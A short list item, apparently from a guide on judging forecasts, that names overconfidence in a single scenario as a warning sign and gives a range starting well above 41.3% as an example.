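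- One scenario given all the weight: the forecast has no probability for a delay, a disappointing release or a change in the test. In this example, the sign would be a range that starts well above 41.3%.
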